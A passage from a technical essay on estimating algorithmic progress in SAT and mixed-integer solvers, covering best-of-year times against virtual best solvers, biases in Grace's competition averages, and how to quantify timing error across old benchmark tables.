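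SAT solvers specialise in a similar way. In the re-runs by Biere and colleagues, Kissat-MAB finished the most 2022 instances, 284, but was the fastest on only 23. CaDiCaL from 2019 finished 266 and was the fastest on 36. A 2011 solver called March finished just 44 but was the fastest on 17. A history that includes only the overall winners would therefore omit the best program available for some formulas.

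Users can also run several solvers at once. *The International SAT Solver Competitions*, by Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, describes a 2011 entry called ppfolio, which simply ran a few existing solvers in parallel, with no communication between them. Olivier Roussel, one of the organisers, had submitted it as a lower bound on what such methods could achieve, and it did unexpectedly well. Anyone with a multi-core computer can therefore get at least part of the virtual best solver's advantage.

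But best-of-year times leave out the processor time used by running several solvers in parallel. If 50 solvers run until one finishes after 10 seconds, they use 500 seconds of processor time, but a best-of-year time counts only the 10 seconds the user waits. In the example from Marques-Silva's table, running Chaff and Minisat side by side would use twice the best-of-year time in processor seconds. Measured in processor time, the speed-up to Picosat would be 1.8, close to the figure for Minisat alone, instead of 0.9.

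A user with one processor would have to guess which solver would be fastest on a new formula. SATzilla, a program that tries to predict which of several solvers will suit a given formula, offers some evidence of how well such guesses work. In the 2009 final, its best version solved 195 application instances, compared with 204 for the winner and 229 for the virtual best solver. It did better on random formulas, solving 365 in the first stage against 317 for the next-best entrant, but the virtual best solver solved 459. The comparison is a little unfair to SATzilla, which could choose only from solvers that its developers had when they built it.

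The organisers use both definitions. Järvisalo and colleagues define the state of the art as the set of problems that current solvers can solve, which is effectively a virtual best solver. They conclude that a portfolio of old winners cannot advance the state of the art, even though building one is an easy way to do well. The medals, however, go to individual solvers. As a compromise, LIACS's *Sparkle SAT Challenge 2018* (2018) ranked solvers by marginal contribution, which is how much worse the combined result would be without them. A strong solver can score poorly on this measure if another entrant is nearly as good on the same instances.

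For a history of algorithms, the virtual best solver seems the better choice because it shows what a year's methods could do collectively. The winner's time is more relevant to what a typical user gained. A series that starts with one cannot switch to the other partway through.

### Grace's analysis of the SAT competitions

Grace used best-of-year times to compare the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Of the 1,294 industrial and handcrafted instances in those competitions, she studied the 189 that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one entrant solved. For each one, she divided the fastest time in the later competition by the fastest time in the earlier one:

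| | 2007 to 2009 | 2009 to 2011 | Both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 138 | 51 | 189 |
| Mean ratio of later to earlier time | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Reduction in time per year | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Processors | Same 3.00 GHz Xeons | 3.00 GHz, then 2.67 GHz Xeons | |

The overall figure of 19% lies closer to the 13% for unchanged machines than to the later 36%, since the earlier interval supplied almost three-quarters of the comparisons. If both intervals had equal weight, the ratio over the four years would be 0.75 × 0.41, or about 0.31, which is a reduction of about 25% a year. (These results do not match the 5 to 15% in the opening summary of Grace's survey.)

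The annual reduction nearly tripled when the machines changed, so hardware is an obvious suspect. Grace doubts that it explains the difference, because she thinks the 2011 machines were only somewhat faster overall. She also considered whether the later interval simply had more of the difficult instances, which tend to improve most. Her results by difficulty, with the number of instances in brackets, are:

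| Earlier best time | 2007 to 2009 | 2009 to 2011 | First ratio divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 0.85 (18) | 0.63 (2) | 1.3 |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 0.77 (47) | 0.63 (12) | 1.2 |
| Over 100 seconds | 0.71 (73) | 0.32 (37) | 2.2 |

Times fell further in the later interval at every level of difficulty, so the mix of instances cannot fully explain the difference. With the earlier interval's mix, the later interval's mean ratio would have been about 0.47 instead of 0.41. Grace does note that instances within each level also seem to have become harder.

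The last column, which is not in her survey, gives some further support to her view of the hardware. If solvers had improved equally in both intervals and the new machines were faster by a constant factor, that factor should be the same at every level of difficulty, but it is about 1.2 for moderately hard instances and 2.2 for the hardest. If the new machines were only 1.2 times as fast, most of the additional gain on the hardest instances came from solvers.

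I consider that conclusion tentative because the two easier levels together have only 14 instances in the later interval. The new machines also had sixteen times as much memory and four times as much cache. Long runs accumulate more learned clauses, so the machine factor may have been larger for hard instances.

### More entrants make the best time shorter

A best-of-year time can fall even if no solver improves. If all the solvers in a competition are equally good and their times on an instance differ only by chance, the best time is likely to be shorter in a year when more solvers enter.

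To put a number on this, suppose that the natural logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the times then lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical time. With $n$ solvers, the typical best time is

$$t_{\text{best}} = t_{\text{typical}} \times e^{-0.5\,d_n}$$

where $d_n$ is how far, on average, the lowest of $n$ values lies below the middle of the curve, in standard deviations. This distance is 1.54 for 10 solvers and 2.04 for 30. If a typical run takes 100 seconds, the best of 10 takes about 46 seconds and the best of 30 about 36. The best time has fallen by 22% with no progress at all, which is nearly as much as the 25% that Grace measured between 2007 and 2009.

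The actual number of entrants grew more slowly. Järvisalo and colleagues count 47 solvers in 2007, 54 in 2009 and 73 in 2011. With the same spread of 0.5, this growth would shorten best times by about 3% from 2007 to 2009 and 5% from 2009 to 2011. With a spread of 2, which might be more realistic for solvers of very different designs, the figures would be about 10% and 20%. Growth in entrants could therefore explain a noticeable part of the improvement up to 2009, but only a small part of the 59% fall after that year.

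These estimates are probably too high because they treat the solvers as independent, when many entrants are variants of the same program and tend to be slow on the same instances. Still, small differences between programs can matter. In the 2009 competition's track for lightly modified versions of Minisat, the best of seven versions solved 149 instances and their virtual best solver solved 169.

The two groups that Koch and colleagues compared also differ in how many runs each best time was chosen from. For mixed-integer programs, each old time is the better of two runs, one per solver, while each new time is the best of six, from three solvers that each ran on one core and on eight. If the runs were independent and equally good, the extra runs alone would produce an apparent speed-up of 1.4-fold if the spread were 0.5, or about 4-fold if it were 2. Even the larger figure would leave most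 of their 50-fold improvement intact.

Whether all of this is bias depends on what causes the spread in solving times. A new solver that is reliably fast on some family of formulas is an improvement for people who need to solve them, even if it is no better than the others on average. But if its best times came from lucky random choices, later users cannot count on getting them.

### Dividing by the first year's time

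Grace's averages have another bias, which works against progress. She divided each later time by the earlier time and then took the ordinary mean of the ratios. To see what this does, suppose that solvers do not change and that luck makes every instance take either 50 or 200 seconds, with equal probability, in each competition. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Earlier time | Later time | Later / earlier | Earlier / later |
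|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 200 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | | 1.56 | 1.56 |

From the same data, an analyst who divides by the earlier time would conclude that solving now takes 56% longer, while one who divides by the later time would report a 1.56-fold speed-up.

Grace had good reason to divide by each instance's earlier time. The best times in the competitions range over about six orders of magnitude, so the total time would depend almost entirely on the slowest few instances. Dividing gives each instance equal weight, as if the test set contained enough copies of each so that every instance took the same total time in the first year. But an instance solved unusually quickly by luck in the first year then gets too much weight, and its time tends to return to normal in the second year. Grace says that her rates of progress are therefore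 systematic underestimates, and that the problem is worst when luck varies independently from one instance to another.

If luck follows the same bell curve in both years, with standard deviation $\sigma$, it multiplies the mean ratio by $e^{\sigma^2}$. For single runs with a spread of 0.5, this factor is 1.28, so a measured ratio of 0.75 would correspond to a true ratio of about 0.58. The best of 50 times varies much less than a single time, with a spread of about 0.23, so the inflation is only about 5% and the true ratio would be about 0.71. A geometric mean avoids the problem because a fourfold rise and a fourfold fall cancel. Koch and colleagues used a version of it for their speed-ups.

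The two biases partly offset each other in Grace's data. With a spread of 0.5, the additional entrants in 2009 would lower the mean ratio by about 3%, while dividing by the first year's time would raise it by about 5%, so her 0.75 would be nearly right. With a larger spread, the second bias would grow faster than the first, because the second depends on the square of the spread.

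## How measurement variation can be estimated

Grace says that the disagreement between Marques-Silva's two tables should give some idea of the variation in measurement, but she does not quantify it. The four ratios between the tables allow a rough estimate, and repeated runs of other solvers suggest possible causes of the variation.

### The gap between the tables and the scatter around it

The times in the year table are 3.0 to 5.8 times as long as those in the solver table. Logarithms suit such ratios because "twice as long" and "half as long" are errors of the same size on a log scale.

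| Instance and year | Ratio | Natural logarithm | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136, 1994 | 3.00 | 1.10 | −0.47 |
| ssa2670-136, 1996 | 5.45 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| bf1355-638, 1994 | 5.81 | 1.76 | 0.19 |
| bf1355-638, 1996 | 5.50 | 1.70 | 0.14 |

The mean logarithm is 1.56, so the year table's times are generally 4.8 times as long as the other source's. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.31, so a single ratio typically differs from this systematic gap by a factor of about 1.37.

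Each ratio contains an error from both tables. If the errors are independent and equally large, their variances add up to the variance of the ratio, so each table has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.31}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.22$$

which is a factor of about 1.25. Nothing in the data shows that the errors really are equal. One table could be almost exact and the other responsible for nearly all of the scatter.

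The gap cancels from any speed-up within one table, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still measures a change in weight correctly. The scatter does not cancel, because a speed-up combines two times with separate errors. The typical error of a speed-up is therefore again a factor of 1.37.

### Four ratios from two formulas

Four values are too few to estimate either quantity precisely. If the logarithms are assumed to be normally distributed, the 95% confidence intervals are 2.9 to 7.9 for the gap and 1.2 to 3.2 for the scatter. Most of the scatter comes from one entry, the 1994 time for ssa2670-136. Without it, the gap would be 5.6 and the scatter a factor of only 1.03. The estimate therefore depends on whether that entry is a rare anomaly or representative of the problems in old tables.

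Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the two ratios for one formula could share an error, perhaps from the cache effect described earlier. In the extreme case there are only two independent values, one per formula, and the interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 40. That range includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no gap.

Rounding matters less. The gap would stay between 4.4 and 5.3 even if every time were off by the most that rounding allows, in whichever direction changes the gap most. Rounding errors of typical size would account for only about 6% of the variance among the four ratios, and nearly all of that comes from Grasp's time of 0.02 seconds on bf1355-638.

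Timeouts exclude extreme ratios. Posit took 310.93 seconds on bf1355-638 in the solver table, so if the year table's time had been more than 9.6 times as long, it would have passed the 3,000-second limit and there would be no ratio to calculate. As noted earlier, a ratio slightly below 1 would also have lost the pair. The remaining pairs of slow runs therefore agree fairly well, which makes the scatter look smaller than it is.

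### The effect on yearly rates

An error in a total speed-up becomes smaller when one spreads it over many years. If the total is wrong by a factor $g$ and the period is $T$ years, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of

$$g^{1/T}$$

| Period | Yearly error from a 4.8-fold gap | Yearly error from a 1.37-fold scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.2-fold | 17% |
| 4 years | 48% | 8% |
| 7 years | 25% | 5% |
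| 14 years | 12% | 2% |

The middle column applies when the earlier time comes from one table and the later time from the other. Over fourteen years, the error is 12% a year, comparable to the 5 to 15% yearly gains that Grace reports for the SAT competitions. A historian who took the 1994 times from the year table and the 2008 times from the solver table could report progress of that size even if solvers had not improved.

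A very large speed-up is still clear evidence of progress despite the same error. If a mixed pair of times shows a thousandfold speed-up, correcting for the gap gives either about 200-fold or about 4,800-fold, depending on which table supplied the earlier time. However, the yearly rate over a short period would still be very uncertain.

Adding instances reduces only the error from scatter. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 instances reduces a factor of 1.37 to about 1.03, but the 4.8-fold gap does not change.

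### Running the same solver again

The four ratios don't show what causes the scatter. One possible cause is chance within the solver, which researchers have measured most thoroughly for mixed-integer programs. A solver for these problems repeatedly scores its options and takes the best. When two options have the same score, it often takes whichever comes first, so the order of the input affects the search. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) describes a test in which researchers shuffled the rows and columns of 67 problems and solved each problem 100 times with SCIP, a non-commercial solver. Shuffling doesn't change the mathematical problem, but the slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest on the least variable problem and 915 times as long on the most variable one.

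If the logarithms of the times followed a bell curve, those extremes would correspond to standard deviations of about 0.05 and 1.4, or factors of 1.05 and 3.9. Marques-Silva's tables, with a factor of 1.25 per table, would be well within that range.

Changing the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices, has a similar effect. On 87 problems from a public collection, CPLEX took a geometric mean of 50.6 seconds with its default seed and 29.9 seconds when the testers kept the best of five other seeds for each problem. Gurobi took 43.7 and 30.1 seconds. Part of the difference arises because the best of several runs tends to be faster than a single run, and this effect can be used to estimate the spread. The best of five values from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so a single run would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6 for CPLEX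 and 1.4 for Gurobi.

Averaging over problems removes much, but not all, of this luck. Lodi and Tramontani compared two seeds of the same CPLEX version on 3,121 problems. The solver took a different path on 2,264 of them. The second seed was at least 10% faster on 581 problems and at least 10% slower on 588, and the average times were equal. But on the 236 hardest problems that at least one seed solved, the second seed was 8% slower on average. An 8% change between two years of a competition could therefore be noise if the test set has only a few hundred hard instances.

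#### The same code on two computers

A new computer can also change the search itself. In an example that Lodi and Tramontani take from Emilie Danna, CPLEX 11 solved a sports-scheduling problem in 2,731 iterations of its linear-programming method on a Linux machine, but the same code needed 122,948 on an AIX machine, 45 times as many. Computers and compilers can round decimal numbers differently, and a difference in the last digit can create or break a tie. When this happens, the machine factor for a single problem includes a large element of chance, which counting operations would not remove.

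SAT solvers work mainly with true and false values, so rounding can affect them in fewer places, although many use decimal scores to choose their next guess. If both of Marques-Silva's tables used the same version of Posit, the same input file and the same choices, luck in the search would affect both times equally and cancel from the ratio. It would add to the scatter only if something had changed, such as the solver's version or the order of the clauses. Shuffling the file and rerunning a deterministic solver therefore shows how lucky its recorded time was, whereas rerunning it on the same file does not.

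#### Heavy-tailed search times

Some solvers have heavy-tailed search times, which means that extremely long runs are rare but not rare enough to ignore. This can happen when a solver makes a bad early guess and has to search a huge region without solutions before undoing it. Lodi and Tramontani point to an extensive literature on such erratic behaviour in SAT solving and artificial intelligence.

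A simple model of a heavy tail is

$$P(\text{time} > t) = \left(\frac{t_{\min}}{t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $t_{\min}$ is the shortest possible time, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the tail heavier. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and the shortest time is one second. Half of the runs take more than 2 seconds, one in ten takes more than 10 seconds, and one in a thousand takes more than 1,000. If the logarithms instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, only one run in a thousand would take more than about 4.7 times the typical time.

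When $\alpha$ is 1 or below, the average time is infinite. The average of a series of runs never converges, because sooner or later a single run takes longer than all the earlier ones combined. The median is still finite, and the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of $1/\alpha$, which is another reason to analyse old times in logarithms. A timeout makes the average finite by cutting off the tail, but the average then depends on the time limit.

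The spread can also change as solvers improve. Lodi and Tramontani report that a better rule for choosing which variable to split on made CPLEX three times as fast on satisfiability problems and cut the variability on those problems by 36%. A spread measured on modern solvers may therefore understate the spread for solvers from 1994.

#### Instances chosen for being hard

Choosing instances by their measured times turns run-to-run luck into a bias. Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci selected 38 problems that were difficult for CPLEX and made nine versions of each by adding one redundant constraint, which changed the order of the variables but not the solutions. CPLEX was faster on eight of the nine new sets than on the originals, and its time fell by about 15% on average. The selection had favoured problems on which the original run was unlucky, so almost any change helped.

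Lodi and Tramontani show that this can reverse a conclusion. They compared CPLEX with and without one useful component. When they classed a problem as hard if either version was slow on it, removing the component made CPLEX 23% slower on the hardest problems. When they used only the full version's times to decide which problems were hard, removing the component appeared to make CPLEX 18% faster.

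A collection of formulas that solvers of the time could not solve is biased in the same way towards later solvers. In Grace's competition averages, dividing by a lucky first-year time biases the result in the opposite direction, so the net effect depends on how the organisers selected the instances. An error of 15 or 20% is trivial next to the early jumps in the year table but serious over two years of competition.

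### The state of the machine

Even when a solver repeats the same search, its time depends on what else the computer is doing. Wendler and colleagues measured this with CPAchecker, a program that looks for errors in other programs. They ran it on 4,011 C programs and compared the total processor time for the 2,414 it could handle within the limits. All the runs used one machine with two eight-core processors.

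| Change in how the runs share the machine | Increase in processor time |
|---|---|
| Two runs share one core instead of having a core each | 53% |
| Eight runs share one processor instead of one run having it alone, at a fixed clock speed | 22% |
| The same, with automatic clock speed | 39% |
| Every run uses memory attached to the other processor | 6.8% |
| Both processors run eight copies each, instead of only one processor | 14% |

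Many processors let one physical core alternate between two programs, which then compete for its circuits. Programs on separate cores can still compete for the shared cache and the connection to main memory. A processor also adjusts its clock speed automatically, running faster when most of its cores are idle. On a machine with two processors, each reaches its own memory faster than the other's.

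Wendler and colleagues could not explain the 14% increase in the last row. They had given each run memory next to its own processor and ruled out several other causes, and the effect did not appear on two AMD machines. Some runs took almost twice as long, while others were unaffected. They warn that none of these percentages will apply to other programs and computers.

Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2021), in *Complications for Computational Experiments from Modern Processors*, ran the SAT solver CaDiCaL on the 200 instances of the time-leap experiment. On a six-core laptop processor, CaDiCaL solved 191 instances when one copy ran, 189 when six ran at once, and 176 when twelve did. The total time for the solved instances rose from 3.8 hours to 6.1 and then 7.2, even though the later totals cover fewer instances. Across their experiments, differences in setup changed the number of solved instances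 by 5 to 40% on the same hardware.

The laptop solved 160 instances with its clock speed set to 0.5 GHz and 189 at 2.0 GHz. The 1999 Pentium III, which also runs at about 0.5 GHz, solved only 98. A record that gives the clock speed but not the processor model therefore omits much of what determines the running time.

Researchers could avoid these effects by running one solver at a time, but large experiments need too much computing for that. Fichte, Geibinger and colleagues point out in *Parallel Empirical Evaluations* that a single personal computer cannot handle such experiments, so researchers distribute the work over clusters. Old tables may have had a simpler problem, which is that other people or programs were using the machine. Fichte and colleagues say that differences of 30% or more are common in that case, and few records from the 1990s show whether the tester had sole use of the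 computer.

#### Repeats under one setup

Repeated runs can take very similar times and still miss most of this variation. In *Variance and Resource Usage of Computational Experiments*, Sivarasa (2026) ran four configurations of a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal, five times per task on 133 tasks. The runs used a shared cluster at the University of Basel and had a five-minute limit. For tasks that took more than about a second, the standard deviation was below roughly 3% of the mean. Times for very short tasks varied much more in relative terms, because a delay of a few milliseconds is a large part of a short run.

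Five repeats give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the times follow a bell curve, a measured spread of 3% is compatible with a true spread of about 1.8% to 8.6%. Even 8.6% is far below the scatter of 25% per table in the SAT data, so ordinary timing noise on runs of several seconds or minutes is unlikely to explain the odd 1994 ratio. A different search, a different solver or a machine factor that depends on the formula would explain it better.

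The steady Basel runs are also consistent with the 53% that Wendler and colleagues measured, because the two experiments changed different things. If a tester always runs eight solvers at once, every time in the table is too long by a similar amount. Repeats under the same conditions agree with each other, so the error adds to the difference between that table and others rather than to the scatter among repeats.

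*Pitfalls of benchmarking on modern systems* (Marr, 2026) describes two ways to deal with variation in run times. A tester can collect many runs and treat their spread as part of the result, or control the causes, for instance by fixing the clock speed and tying each part of a program to one core. Control is better for deciding which of two modern solvers is faster. But judging an old record requires knowing how much times vary without such controls, so repeating the runs under deliberately different conditions is more useful.

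### Competition times that barely changed

The SAT competitions may provide an unplanned measurement of run error. Grace plotted how the best time on each of 189 instances changed between consecutive competitions. The ratios of later to earlier time are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with a few much higher, but the plot has a flat spot where about 6% of the times, or about 11 instances, changed by less than 1%. An even spread would put at most about four instances in that range.

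Grace doesn't explain the flat spot. The same solver may have been the fastest in both 2007 and 2009. The processors were identical in both years, so a deterministic solver would repeat its search and take almost exactly the same time. The times could also match if they were very short and the system recorded them in coarse steps.

If the first explanation is right, run error can be below 1% on fixed hardware. The flat spot does not show how large the error usually is, because a repeated run that differed by 3% could not be distinguished from the real improvements. A researcher could estimate the usual error by looking up solver names in the competition records and comparing the times of every solver that ran unchanged in both years, not only the winners. The differences between 2007 and 2009 would measure run error, and those between 2009 and 2011, when the processors changed, would also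 measure the machine factor that Grace had to judge from specifications.

The same plot shows how much a few extreme values can affect an average. If the ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their mean would be 0.50, a reduction of 29% per year. Grace's actual mean is 0.65, a reduction of 19% per year. She mentions five outlier instances that initially took a long time and became up to ten times slower. Five instances with an average ratio of about 6 would raise the mean from 0.50 to 0.65, so less than 3% of the sample may account for the whole difference between the two rates.

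Competitions that generate new random formulas each year have another source of variation, because later formulas may be easier or harder by chance. About half of the formulas are satisfiable, and satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas take very different amounts of time to solve, so the median jumps depending on which group it falls in. Grace therefore used the 25th and 75th percentiles. Over all the competitions, solving time fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile and 29% a year at the 75th. These rates can differ because they measure progress on easier and harder formulas, but a single published rate would not show the difference.

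### A procedure for historical records

A researcher with several old tables can begin by listing every entry that shares an instance and a solver, or at least an instance and a year. These matches are the only direct evidence about the gap between sources. A simple model for them is

$$\log t_{isk} = m_{is} + c_k + e_{isk}$$

where $m_{is}$ is the typical log time of solver $s$ on instance $i$, $c_k$ is the effect of source $k$, and $e_{isk}$ is scatter. If the tables give only years, the year takes the place of the solver.

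A model with one effect per solver for all instances would be simpler, but it would greatly overestimate measurement error here. In the solver table, Grasp is 62 times as fast as Posit on one formula and about 15,500 times as fast on the other, and the model would treat this 250-fold difference as error.

The model fits eight times from Marques-Silva's tables. It estimates four typical times and one difference between the sources, which leaves three independent pieces of information about the scatter. The estimates, given earlier, are a gap of 4.8 between the sources and a scatter of a factor of 1.25 per table.

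The model treats timeouts as lower bounds. For a finished run, the fit uses the probability of the recorded time, and for a run stopped at 3,000 seconds, it uses the probability that the run would have taken longer than that. Suppose the solver table listed a run as more than 1,800 seconds and the year table listed the same run at 2,000. The year table's time would be at most 1.1 times the solver table's, which would be strong evidence against a general gap of 4.8. Entering 1,800 as a finishing time, or dropping the pair, would lose that evidence.

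A researcher who joins two sources covering different years should correct for the difference in their time scales, and that correction has its own error. For example, dividing the year table's 0.95 seconds for ssa2670-136 in 1998 by 4.8 gives 0.20 seconds on the solver table's scale. But a single new ratio could plausibly lie between 1.6 and 14.5, so the 95% range for the converted time is 0.07 to 0.60 seconds. The solver table lists 0.22 seconds for 1996, which falls within that range, so the joined series cannot show whether solving became faster or slower over those two years.

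It is usually better to calculate each speed-up within one source and then average the logarithms across sources. For 1994 to 1996 this gives:

| Instance | Year table | Solver table | Combined | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136 | 34-fold | 62-fold | 46-fold | 23 to 92 |
| bf1355-638 | 16,400-fold | 15,500-fold | 16,000-fold | 8,000 to 32,000 |

These intervals cover only measurement scatter, and they assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed. They do not cover the choice of instances or any improvement in hardware between the two years.

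If an old solver still runs, new runs can check the estimate of scatter. Gurobi advises users to run a model many times with different seeds to see how much its solution time varies. A solver without a seed can be run on shuffled copies of the same formula. If Posit's time on ssa2670-136 varied by a factor of two across shuffled copies, that variation could explain the 1994 entry, provided the two tables used differently ordered files.

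Several effects cannot be separated without knowing which machines were used. The source effect $c_k$ combines the speed of the computer with the compiler, the kind of time recorded, the number of programs running at once, and any general tendency of the person who collected the times to choose faster solvers. More overlapping entries would narrow the interval around 4.8 but would not show how much each of these causes contributes. If a source used a newer computer for each year, the hardware improvement is also part of the typical times $m_{is}$ and cannot be distinguished from algorithmic progress. If the machine factor depends on the solver or the formula, as it did in Prosser's experiments, the difference becomes part of the scatter, together with luck and copying mistakes.
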